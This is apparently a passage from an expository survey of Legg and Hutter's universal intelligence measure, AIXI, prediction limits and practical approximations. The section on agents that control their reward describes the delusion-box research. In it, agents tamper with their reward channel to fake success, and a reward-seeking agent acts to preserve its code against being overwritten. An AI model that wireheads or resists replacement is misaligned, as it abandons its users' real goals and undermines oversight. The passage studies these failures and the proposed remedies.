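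To turn the definition into a workable test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also depends on how long a program runs, because people would not usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to finish. An environment would then count as less simple the longer its program ran, but an agent's own running time would still not affect its measured intelligence.

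The rat example shows that using few resources is not enough for intelligence, but it doesn't answer Wang's objection. Wang sees intelligence as a way of coping with too little time and information to work everything out. AIXI has unlimited computation, so it can try every possibility. Legg and Hutter therefore consider it the most intelligent agent possible, while someone who agrees with Wang can say it doesn't need intelligence. Which of them is right depends on whether "intelligence" refers to success or to a way of achieving it.

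The dispute is smaller in practice, because Legg and Hutter accept that AI research should look for algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. Calculating that ratio requires a measure of intelligence that doesn't already include computation, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

### Agents that control their own reward

Legg and Hutter recognised that an agent with full control of its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to a person taking drugs. Placing the reward in the environment only partly avoids this, because a capable agent can change its environment, possibly including whatever produces the reward. According to *Delusion Box*, an entry on the discussion site GreaterWrong, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users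 were trying to train it to do.

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* modelled this worry by placing a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. All the agent's observations, including its reward, pass through the box. In each round the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to report a reward of 1 in every round.

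Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the existence of such a box, and expects an average reward of r per round without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, since the agent gets the full reward if the box exists. Not using it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that the agent gets the full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

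P > 1 / (2 − r)

If the agent can earn 0.5 honestly, it needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists before it will cheat. If it can earn 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. The more it can earn honestly, the surer it must be, but as long as its expected reward is below 1, it will still cheat if it is sure enough.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents, all with AIXI's way of planning but with different aims.

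| Agent | Aim | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | As much reward as possible | Sets its reward to 1 and still observes everything else |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show a fixed goal achieved, as soon as possible | Produces those observations itself |
| Prediction-seeking | As many correct predictions as possible | Replaces its observations with a sequence that is easy to predict |
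| Knowledge-seeking | As much information about the world as possible | Does not use it consistently, because the box hides the complex world behind it |

Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments", not theorems. Their claim about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment, though they expect a learning version to behave the same way. Their argument about the reward-seeking agent is stronger because it requires only the inequality above and an agent that has explored enough to believe the box exists.

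They then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a special case, the code can only be replaced by a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and gets no reward. The best reward-seeking agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code, because it can collect the full reward for as long as it survives.

None of this makes Υ inconsistent. A program can simulate a world that contains a delusion box, so the sum includes such worlds, and an agent that uses the box to delude itself earns a high value in them. But Legg and Hutter wanted to formalise a definition of intelligence based on achieving goals, and a robot that resets its reward counter instead of tidying the room has not achieved the goal of tidying it. A measure that scored this as failure would need some standard of success other than the reward the agent receives.

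Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed an agent that calculates how well it is doing from its model of the world, which it infers from its whole history, rather than directly from its latest observation. A robot built this way to tidy a room has no reason to make its camera show a tidy one, because an accurate model would include the altered camera and the untidy room. This works only if the model is accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replied that agents with inaccurate models have simpler and worse problems. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

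In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) distinguish the inner reward, which reflects how well the agent is really doing, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. The two are equal in an honest state, but in a deluded state the observed reward may stay at its maximum whatever the inner reward is. Their agent treats the observed reward as evidence about what it should value, which removes its main reason to cheat. Legg returned to the problem at DeepMind as a co-author, with Orseau, Hutter and others, of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017).

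These solutions resemble the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter had left out to keep the mathematics simple. They work when a designer can decide what the agent values. A measure for arbitrary systems cannot rely on them, because a tester who treats a machine as a closed box can record its reward but not inspect its model of the world.

### Which goals a reward can express

Even if the agent never tampers with its reward, a stream of numbers might be unable to express some goals. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the contrary "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward.

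Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the agent's current situation and action. For example, an agent might alternate between two rooms, each with buttons A and B, and have the task of using one button in the first room and the other in the second, in either arrangement. The two correct policies, AB and BA, together use each of the four possible rewards once, and so do the two wrong ones, AA and BB. Both pairs therefore have the same combined reward. If the correct policies tie for the highest total, the wrong ones must tie with them, so no choice of rewards makes only the correct policies best.

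Abel and colleagues give another example on a grid, where the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is. They also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some tasks had no suitable reward under nearly all conditions.

These results apply to "Markov" rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action. Rewards in Υ can depend on the whole history. The up-and-down game that Legg and Hutter used to rank simple agents gives a reward when an action differs from the previous one. A Markov reward cannot express this rule when the state leaves out the previous action. A similar environment could reward pressing a different button in the second room.

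Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. If the reward may depend on the whole history, four conditions suffice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s:

- Given any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
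- The ranking never goes in a circle.
- Mixing both options with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which is better.
- If one option lies between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.

Any goal that meets these conditions gives each history a numerical utility, and the reward for each step is the change in utility. If fetching coffee raises utility from 0 to 0.6 and spilling it lowers utility to 0.1, the rewards are 0.6 and −0.5. A Markov reward needs a fifth condition, which is that putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor. This factor acts as the discount.

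Some human goals fail these conditions. A person may be unable to rank justice against mercy and yet not regard them as equally good, which breaks the first condition. Someone who cares about risk itself may break the third. Bowling and colleagues also note that calculating a reward based on the whole history may require perfect memory. Υ further requires that rewards be computable, never be negative and total at most 1. This rules out the −0.5 for spilt coffee, so their construction does not carry over directly.

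For goals that can be ranked consistently, reward is therefore a reasonable stand-in, and the limits that Abel and colleagues found do not apply to Υ. Researchers at DeepMind proposed in 2021 that maximising reward is also enough to produce intelligence, but that is a separate claim.

Another objection is that an agent which cannot choose its goals is merely a powerful optimiser. Legg answers that people may not choose their deepest goals either. Someone who decides to become a scientist or a rock star, for example, may be following an inherited drive for status. He notes that such ideas from evolutionary psychology are controversial and does not defend them. He also thinks people should want to set a machine's main objective themselves.

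### An agent outside its world

Υ treats the agent and the environment as separate things that exchange signals, and the delusion box is one result of this simplification. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not expect the game to simulate the player. A real machine is part of the world it acts in, and other things in that world can damage or alter its memory and processor. Researchers call the study of such agents "embedded agency".

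Orseau and Ring (2012) note in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that theories like AIXI, which separate the agent from its environment, assume a perfect record of the past. A real agent's memory is part of the environment, which can change it. They show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. The up-and-down game can illustrate why. If something wipes the agent's memory before every choice, an agent that follows a fixed rule will always make the same move and earn nothing after the first round. An agent that tosses a coin will alternate half the time and collect half the reward, whereas one with a reliable memory could alternate every time without a coin.

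Another difficulty is that AIXI cannot be part of any environment it considers, because a computer could at least approximate all of those environments, while AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. The Υ score therefore tests AIXI only against less powerful opponents.

Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct fix, an agent they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as given and predicts only its perceptions, while joint AIXI uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its actions and perceptions as a single sequence. They tested this on perhaps the simplest environment, in which action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns 0. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule, but they showed that for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never becomes permanently confident that the reward will match the action.

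These sequences are uncomputable, and the proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself, so the failure is proven only for the prediction method. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the mixture's probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. The mixture then learns every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does.

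Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about a version of AIXI from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the organisation that gave Legg his prize. It relies on a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that may themselves consult it. Both the agent and its environments can use the oracle, so an environment can contain the agent or a copy of it. Step-by-step calculations can also approach this agent's behaviour, which makes it easier to approximate than AIXI is known to be. It still assumes unlimited computing time, so it doesn't show how an agent should think when that time is limited. In a more extreme proposal by Orseau and Ring, the agent is just a group of bits in the computer that simulates the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this proposal makes enough assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence.

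Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter and mostly based at Google, developed the idea of self-prediction for worlds with several learning agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent considers whole universes that include itself, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its actions can then be evidence about what similar agents will do.

Their main illustration is a game between two identical copies of an agent. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A copy gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so defecting is the standard choice in game theory, and both copies end up with 1. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one copy's choice does not cause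 the other's.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that such similarities between agents do exist, for instance when several AI systems come from the same base model. They also prove that giving simpler universes more weight leads an agent to expect these similarities. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share much of one program. Occam's razor, which sets the weights in Υ, would therefore also affect how an agent should cooperate.

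These papers redesign the agent. Embedding is harder to build into the score, which is calculated by comparing agents across the same set of environments. If the agent is part of the environment, replacing it with another agent also changes the environment, and it is no longer clear what common test the two agents face. Treating agent and environment as separate is a good approximation for a program that plays games inside a secure computer, but a poor one for a machine that can reach its own hardware, which is the kind of machine a theory of superintelligence most needs to describe.

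### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made a different criticism in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He quoted Legg and Hutter's sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments and saw two ideas in it, skill at tasks and the ability to adapt to new ones. He argued that AI researchers had mostly measured skill, which depends heavily on built-in knowledge and practice. By supplying enough of either, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill without making it better at learning. A chess program's strength may therefore be better evidence of its programmers' abilities than of its own ability to handle something new.

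Legg and Hutter had made a similar complaint about giving human IQ tests to machines. A computer might score respectably using a collection of special-purpose programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, yet be nearly useless at anything else. They thought Υ avoided the problem because it covers so many environments and tests how quickly an agent learns from past data.

Reward earned through built-in knowledge counts as fully towards Υ as reward earned through learning. In the coin game, an agent built to always guess two heads does well from the first round if the coins are heavily loaded towards heads, while an agent that begins by assuming fair coins loses reward until it discovers the bias. The first agent does badly with fair coins, so one fixed habit cannot earn a high Υ. But a few environments can determine most of the score, and a designer who knew the reference machine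 could prepare an agent for them. AIXI is the extreme case, since it starts with essentially the same weights that the score uses.

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of weight × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty measures how much of the solution the training leaves for the system to work out. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gains in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.8. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 2. The other has priors of 0.4 and experience of 1.2, so its ratio is 0.5. They would score the same on a test of skill,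 but by Chollet's definition the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

Chollet's definition deals with built-in knowledge better than Υ does. But it measures priors and experience by the lengths of programs, so, like Υ, it is uncomputable and depends on a reference machine. It also requires someone to choose the range of tasks. Chollet accepted this, arguing that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense and that a useful comparison with people should use tasks people care about. Legg had rejected such a restriction in his thesis because he wanted a concept broader than human intelligence. Chollet's approach is better suited to comparing machines with people, but Υ applies even to agents that have nothing in common with people.

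Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge of objects, counting, shapes and goals, which is meant to limit the advantage of built-in knowledge and practice.

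By Chollet's own definition, the share of puzzles a system solves measures its skill. Measuring its intelligence would also require knowing how much relevant knowledge and practice it had.

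## What no computable agent can do

Legg hoped that incomputable theories such as Solomonoff induction and AIXI would guide the design of programs that could run. By 2008 several researchers had tried to scale the theories down, and Legg called every result "a mere shadow" of the original. In chapter 5 of his thesis, he asked whether they had missed the right method or had reached a limit that no method could pass.

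The chapter began as a few short proofs. Alexey Chernov, a colleague, encouraged Legg to expand them into a full paper, which Legg later called a turning point in his thesis. He published it in 2006 as *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

The paper's results concern prediction, because an agent has to predict its rewards to choose well. A predictor is a program that receives the first digits of an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and always halts with a guess at the next digit. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right after some point, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that point. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so they do not fail for lack of resources.

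### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, a program can run it on the digits so far, append the opposite of its guess, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every digit wrong.

Suppose the predictor guesses whichever digit has appeared more often so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. The first five steps are:

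| Step | Digits so far | Predictor's guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The predictor is wrong every time, although the sequence 10101… is simple. A second predictor, which guesses 0 first and then the opposite of the last digit, makes only one mistake on this sequence. But for the second predictor, the same procedure produces 11111…, which it gets wrong every time and the majority rule gets wrong only once. Logicians call this method of proof a diagonal argument.

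Predictors that give probabilities fail too, because the procedure can write whichever digit the predictor assigns the lower probability. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) shows that even if the procedure estimates each probability only to within one sixth, the predictor's chance of error is at least one third in every round, on a sequence that another computable predictor gets entirely right.

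Legg credited the statistician Philip Dawid with an earlier version of this result, from 1985. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces the argument back to 1963, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam used it against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal logic. Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements. Others have since found related limits, including Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), who studied probabilities for statements of arithmetic in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*.

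Solomonoff's predictor avoids the problem because no program can run it, so no program can write the sequence that would defeat it. A computer can approach its probabilities ever more closely, but Sterkenburg explains that this doesn't help, because anyone using the approximation has to stop at some point and make a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument defeats it. If no program can make that decision, nobody can carry out the method. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal method of prediction. He is not persuaded that Solomonoff's theory is the best compromise between Putnam's two requirements, since one could equally say that it fails both.

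### General predictors have to be long programs

Legg's own contribution starts with the length of the program that generates the sequence that defeats a predictor. The program needs only the predictor's code and a few more instructions that flip each guess. If those instructions take c bits, the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor.

Now suppose that a predictor p learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. The sequence that defeats p must have a complexity above n, because p would otherwise have learned it. So the complexity of p itself must satisfy:

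K(p) > n − c

The constant c depends on the reference machine but not on p or n. A predictor that learns every sequence of up to a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long, however much computing time it has.

Legg also showed that a predictor of about this length is enough. Its code contains a number h, the number of programs of at most n bits that produce digits forever. To guess the next digit, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough digits to include that one. It then follows the first program, in a fixed order, that agrees with everything observed so far. The predictor needs h to determine when to stop waiting, because no general procedure can determine which of the remaining programs will ever produce another digit. Writing down h takes roughly n bits. For n = 1,000, Legg's formula gives about 1,021 bits plus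 a fixed overhead.

The length of the shortest predictor that can learn a sequence measures how hard that sequence is to predict. Legg thought that nobody had studied this measure before. It can be far below Kolmogorov complexity. For example, if a random string of a million bits repeats forever, the shortest program for the sequence has about a million bits, but a short predictor can learn it. The predictor tries every combination of an opening stretch and a repeating block, starting with the shortest, and predicts with the first that fits the bits seen so far. Each wrong combination eventually conflicts with a bit, and only finitely many come before a correct one, so the predictor eventually settles on a correct one.

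At the other extreme, there are sequences that no short predictor can learn to predict. Legg constructed them by counting the errors each short predictor makes and always writing the opposite of what the predictor with the fewest errors guesses. If the only predictors are the majority rule and the alternating rule, and ties go to the majority rule, the sequence starts 10011. After these five digits, the majority rule has made four errors and the alternating rule three. Because the predictor with the fewest errors is wrong every time, every predictor's errors grow without limit.

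To do this for all predictors shorter than n bits, the program has to include the number of such predictors, which again takes about n bits. The resulting sequence has a complexity of about n, and no predictor much shorter than n bits can learn it.

### A time limit removes the difficulty

Sequences that only long predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large n. After seeing n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It discards those that disagree with the observed digits or have not produced the next one, then predicts the digit produced by the first one that remains.

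A sequence that this predictor cannot learn must repeatedly reach an nth digit that takes at least 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the hundredth digit, a computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about 40,000 years. Legg noted that one can still find a short predictor after replacing 2ⁿ with any computable limit that keeps growing, such as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

This is consistent with the diagonal argument. The sequence that defeats the short predictor also has a short program, but that program exceeds the time limit because it has to run the predictor at every step.

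The predictor is too slow to use. After only 20 digits it must run about two million programs for about two million steps each, and each further digit quadruples the work.

Leshem took the idea further in 2026 by limiting the predictors instead of the sequences. He considered all primitive recursive predictors, which are, roughly, programs in which the number of times each loop repeats is set before the loop starts. Such programs always halt, and a computer can list them all. One of these predictors is Prediction by Partial Matching, a method from data compression.

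Leshem's predictor combines all the rules on the list. It gives them starting weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, brings them in gradually, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. On any sequence, its average error ends up no worse than any single rule's. This is a weaker standard than Legg's, which requires the errors to stop, but it applies even to sequences that no program could generate.

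Leshem's predictor is computable but not primitive recursive, and he proved that no primitive recursive predictor could do the same. The diagonal argument explains why, since the sequence that defeats a primitive recursive predictor is itself primitive recursive. He also noted that the method works for smaller lists, such as predictors with a fixed limit on time or memory, but the combined predictor then competes only with the predictors on that list.

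### Predictors that nobody can prove to be powerful

Legg's last theorem applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules in which a computer can check every proof. Each system has a threshold m such that, for every n above m, nobody can prove within the system that any particular program learns all sequences of up to n bits, although infinitely many programs do.

The proof uses a program that searches all possible proofs in the system for one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits. If it finds one, it outputs that predictor. The program is short because it needs only a description of the system and the number n, so if the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor. But by the complexity bound, any description of such a predictor must be at least nearly n bits long. For large n this is a contradiction, so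 the search never succeeds.

For example, suppose the search program takes 850 bits apart from n, and the constant c is 50. Writing 1,000 takes about 18 more bits. A successful search for n = 1,000 would then produce a predictor with a complexity of at most about 868 bits, but the bound requires more than 950.

Legg modelled the proof on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He estimated, without showing a calculation, that for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine m would be about 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence of plain text.

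Legg required only that the system be consistent, but his argument needs slightly more. If the system could prove a false claim about a predictor's power, the search might stop at a predictor that lacks that power, and there would be no contradiction.

Legg concluded that mathematics cannot find these algorithms, but his theorem rules out only proving that an algorithm is one of them. For n = 1,000, his construction with the number h narrows the choice to fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, one for each possible value of h. At least one of these programs must work, so someone could have the right program and never be able to prove it.

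### What Legg concluded for the design of algorithms

Legg concluded that nobody will find a computable theory of prediction that is both elegant and highly general, because a very general predictor has to be complex. He also concluded that researchers can't rely on mathematics alone. Complex algorithms are hard to analyse even before incompleteness becomes a problem, so he expected that developing very general predictors would at some point become mainly experimental. He extended both conclusions to reinforcement learning, since an agent that seeks reward has to predict it, explicitly or implicitly.

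Legg also considered changing the assumptions. Giving predictors extra powers, such as access to an oracle that answers incomputable questions, would make them even less realistic. Restricting only the predictors' resources would leave all the old limits in place, because his results already covered those predictors. Limiting only the computation time of the sequences makes the problem trivial, because a short predictor can then learn them all. Limiting only their memory also makes it trivial, because a program with fixed memory eventually repeats itself. He thought the only reasonable option was to restrict both the sequences and the predictors and ask how fast a predictor learns, but he warned that this would be much harder to analyse.

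In *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) saw "no hope" for a computable general learning algorithm that can learn any computable data.

### Do the theorems matter in practice?

That conclusion is correct, but practical learning systems don't have to learn every computable sequence. The complexity bound applies to predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including those whose next digit would take thousands of years to compute. Legg proved that a specific short program can learn every sequence that anyone could feasibly generate. So neither the complexity bound nor the incompleteness theorem rules out a simple method that provably learns all the sequences people could meet in practice, though the known one is far too slow to use.

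The bound also hardly constrains large systems. A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can take up 16 billion bits, so the theorem would allow it to learn all sequences of up to about that complexity. In practice networks fall far short of this, so something other than the bound limits them.

A finite lookup table like Block's is computable and can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible Υ, so the theorems do not limit how close a computable agent can get to that score. They do suggest that getting very close takes a long program.

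Most of the practical approximations that Legg discussed look for one short description of the data, so they risk learning far more slowly than the theory they approximate. Legg and colleagues compared guarantees for two ways of using the same hypotheses, assuming that one of the hypotheses is true. If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻²⁰, a predictor that averages all the hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, has a total expected error of at most about 14 over all time, by a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. For a predictor that always follows the single most probable hypothesis, the guarantee is about 22 million. Such a predictor often does much better than that, but in some examples its error is exponentially larger than the averaging predictor's.

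Hutter remained more optimistic about a general preference for simplicity. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argued that such a preference can succeed in all interesting problem domains, and they described a classification method inspired by Solomonoff induction that does well on any problem with enough structure. Their argument supports simplicity as a starting assumption, but the diagonal argument still applies to any computable program that adopts it. The sequences that such a program fails to predict may, however, be ones that nobody would ever need to predict.

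## Learning algorithms and tests built from the theory

Researchers were building cut-down versions of AIXI before Legg finished his thesis, and the limits he proved don't settle how well such versions could work. Hutter designed AIXItl, which is computable because it limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but Legg wrote that it would still need "impossibly vast" resources. In 2006 Jan Poland and Hutter built an agent that could run on a real computer. They restricted it to two-player games in which each player chooses between two moves, and it looked at most eight rounds ahead. It learned simple strategies, but the games were far too narrow for a useful AI.

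Legg's own attempt, in the sixth chapter of his thesis, ended up as a general learning rule that no longer looks much like AIXI.

### A learning rule that sets its own rate

AIXI chooses actions by their expected future reward, so Legg looked for a better way to estimate that quantity. The usual method is temporal difference learning. A program keeps an estimate of future reward for each state, meaning each situation it can be in. When it moves to another state, it adjusts the estimate for the state it has just left:

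new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × next state's estimate − old estimate)

Here γ is the discount rate, and the learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.1 and the move brings no reward. If the old estimate is 0.5 and the next state's estimate is 0.8, the target value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the estimate rises to 0.522.

A more powerful version, TD(λ), also adjusts states that the program visited earlier. Each state has an eligibility trace, a number that rises by 1 at every visit and then shrinks at a rate that depends on λ. The program multiplies each state's adjustment by its trace, so recently visited states change most.

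Users have to choose the learning rate α by experiment. If it is too high, the estimates never settle, and if it is too low, learning is slow. The best results often require lowering α over time, on a schedule that users also have to find.

The rule that Legg took from Hutter's notes replaces α with a formula. The derivation looks for the estimates that come closest, in total squared error, to the rewards that actually followed each visit to a state. Old visits can count for less, at a rate set by λ. Some of the rewards are still in the future, so the derivation substitutes the program's current estimate for them. The result is the TD(λ) update with this learning rate:

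learning rate = 1/(N′ − γE′) × N′/N

N is the number of visits to the state whose estimate is changing. For the state the program has just entered, N′ is the number of visits and E′ is the trace. Legg explained the factor N′/N as a way to learn faster from a state with a well-tested estimate, but said he had no clear intuition for the other factor.

This explanation is incomplete, because when E′ is zero, N′ cancels and the rate is just 1/N, as in an ordinary running average. After five visits to the current state, the rate is then 0.2, however often the program has visited the next state. The trace raises the rate when the program returns to a state it left recently. With N still at 5, γ = 0.9, N′ = 2 and E′ = 1, the rate becomes about 0.36. This correction arises in the derivation because the current state's estimate appears on both sides of its own equation.

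Legg called the algorithm HL(λ) and tested it first on a chain of 21 states. The system moves up or down the chain at random. From either end it jumps back to the middle, with a reward of 1 from one end and −1 from the other. Over 10,000 steps, HL(λ) learned quickly and finished with accurate, stable estimates. TD(λ) with α = 0.13 was fast but became unstable. With α = 0.07 it was slower and more accurate, but its error still reached a minimum after about 4,000 steps and then grew.

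On a chain of 51 states, Legg also gave TD(λ) learning rates that shrank with the square root or cube root of time. This brought TD(λ) much closer to HL(λ), but over 300 runs he found no schedule that beat HL(λ). He took this as evidence that HL(λ) adapts its rate optimally, but it shows only that the schedules he tried were no better.

HL(λ) still requires a choice of λ. In an unchanging environment λ can be 1, so that all evidence counts equally. HL(λ) performed poorly on the 21-state chain with λ reduced to 0.98, which gives an effective memory of about 50 steps. When Legg changed one of the rewards every 5,000 steps, the best value was about 0.9995, a memory of about 2,000 steps. HL(λ) generally did well in this test too, but it did badly in the second half of the first phase, for reasons Legg could not explain.

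In these tests the system moves by itself, so the only task is to estimate rewards. To test the rule in an agent that acts, Legg inserted it into Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate for each action in each state. He used the Windy Gridworld, a 7 by 10 grid in which the agent must reach a goal while a wind pushes it up one or two rows in some columns. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and sent the agent back to the start.

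Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and Legg averaged the results over 500 runs. Despite much tuning, he could not get ordinary Sarsa(λ) above a discounted future reward of 5.0, which corresponds to reaching the goal about once every 20 steps. The new version started slightly more slowly but easily beat this by the end. With a lower λ, it matched Sarsa(λ) at the start but finished only slightly ahead. It was also about 1.7 times slower per step, because it had to calculate all the learning rates.

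Legg made the same change to Q(λ), another standard algorithm, which learns the value of the best available action. The resulting algorithm, HLQ(λ), had only a modest advantage, and its main benefit was that it didn't need a manually set learning rate.

*Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate* (Hutter and Legg, 2008) described the performance of HL(λ) as superior "in various settings". Those settings were small enough for a table with one entry per state or action. Most practical problems have too many states for that and need a method that generalises between them, which Legg left for later work. He also had no proof that HL(λ) converges to the correct estimates, whereas such proofs exist for TD(λ) under certain assumptions about how the learning rate α decreases.

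### A version of AIXI that can play games

Joel Veness, then a researcher at the University of New South Wales, and colleagues including Hutter kept much more of AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009). They replaced the sum over all programs, which AIXI uses to predict, and the search through all possible futures, which it uses to plan. These two parts make the equation impossible to run.

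For prediction, they wrote every action, observation and reward as a string of bits and used a prediction suffix tree, a model that predicts the next bit from the last few bits. For example, a tree might give a fixed probability if the last bit was 1, but also use the bit before it if the last bit was 0. After 1110, where the last two bits are 10, this tree might give a probability of 0.3 that the next bit is 1.

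The program learns these probabilities by counting. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones, the estimated probability of a one is (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1). After three zeros and a single one, the estimate is 1.5/5, or 0.3.

Simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in AIXI. When the maximum depth is three bits, a tree that ignores the past takes one bit to describe, so its weight is 1/2. The tree in the example takes five bits, so its weight is 1/32.

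There are too many trees to average one at a time. Only 26 trees look back at most three bits, but 677 look back at most four and 458,330 at most five, and Veness and colleagues wanted to look back up to 96 bits. They adapted context tree weighting, an existing method that computes the exact average without listing the trees. At each point it gives half the weight to ignoring any earlier bits and half to looking one bit further back. Repeating this rule covers every tree, and the work for each new bit grows only in proportion to how far back the trees can look.

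The agent uses a version of the method with two changes. The program takes actions as given instead of predicting them. It also keeps a separate set of trees for each bit of a perception, so that it doesn't treat, for example, part of a reward as part of an observation.

Planning takes just as much computation. In noughts and crosses, there are nine possible actions and 19,683 possible observations per round. An exact search nine rounds ahead would in principle have to consider more than 10⁴⁷ sequences, though most could never occur. Veness and colleagues used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which samples a limited number of futures, 500 per decision in most of their experiments.

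Each sample starts from the present. The program picks an action, draws a perception from its own model of the world, and repeats this up to the horizon. It then records the total reward at every point it passed through. To pick actions within the part of the tree it has already explored, it adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried:

score = average reward so far (scaled to between 0 and 1) + C × √(ln T / Tₐ)

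T is the number of samples that have reached this point, Tₐ is the number that took the action, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1 and there have been 100 samples. Ninety took one action and averaged 0.6, and ten took another and averaged 0.5. The actions' scores are about 0.83 and 1.18, so the program tries the second action next. With enough samples, the estimates converge to the result of an exact search using the same model.

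The model also learns from the imagined perceptions within each sample. The planner can therefore choose an action for the information it brings, as AIXI did in the two-button example, provided the benefit arrives within the horizon.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent, which researchers usually call MC-AIXI, on nine small problems:

| Problem | Difficulty | Past bits used | Rounds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
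| Corridor of four cells | Every cell looks the same | 32 | 10 |
| Cheese maze | A mouse sees only the walls next to it | 96 | 8 |
| Tiger | One of two doors hides a tiger, the other gold | 96 | 5 |
| Extended Tiger | The agent can listen only while seated and open doors only while standing | 96 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Every cell looks the same | 96 | 12 |
| Noughts and crosses | The opponent moves at random | 64 | 9 |
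| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent repeats rock after winning with it | 32 | 4 |
| Kuhn poker | A three-card game against an opponent with an optimal strategy | 42 | 2 |
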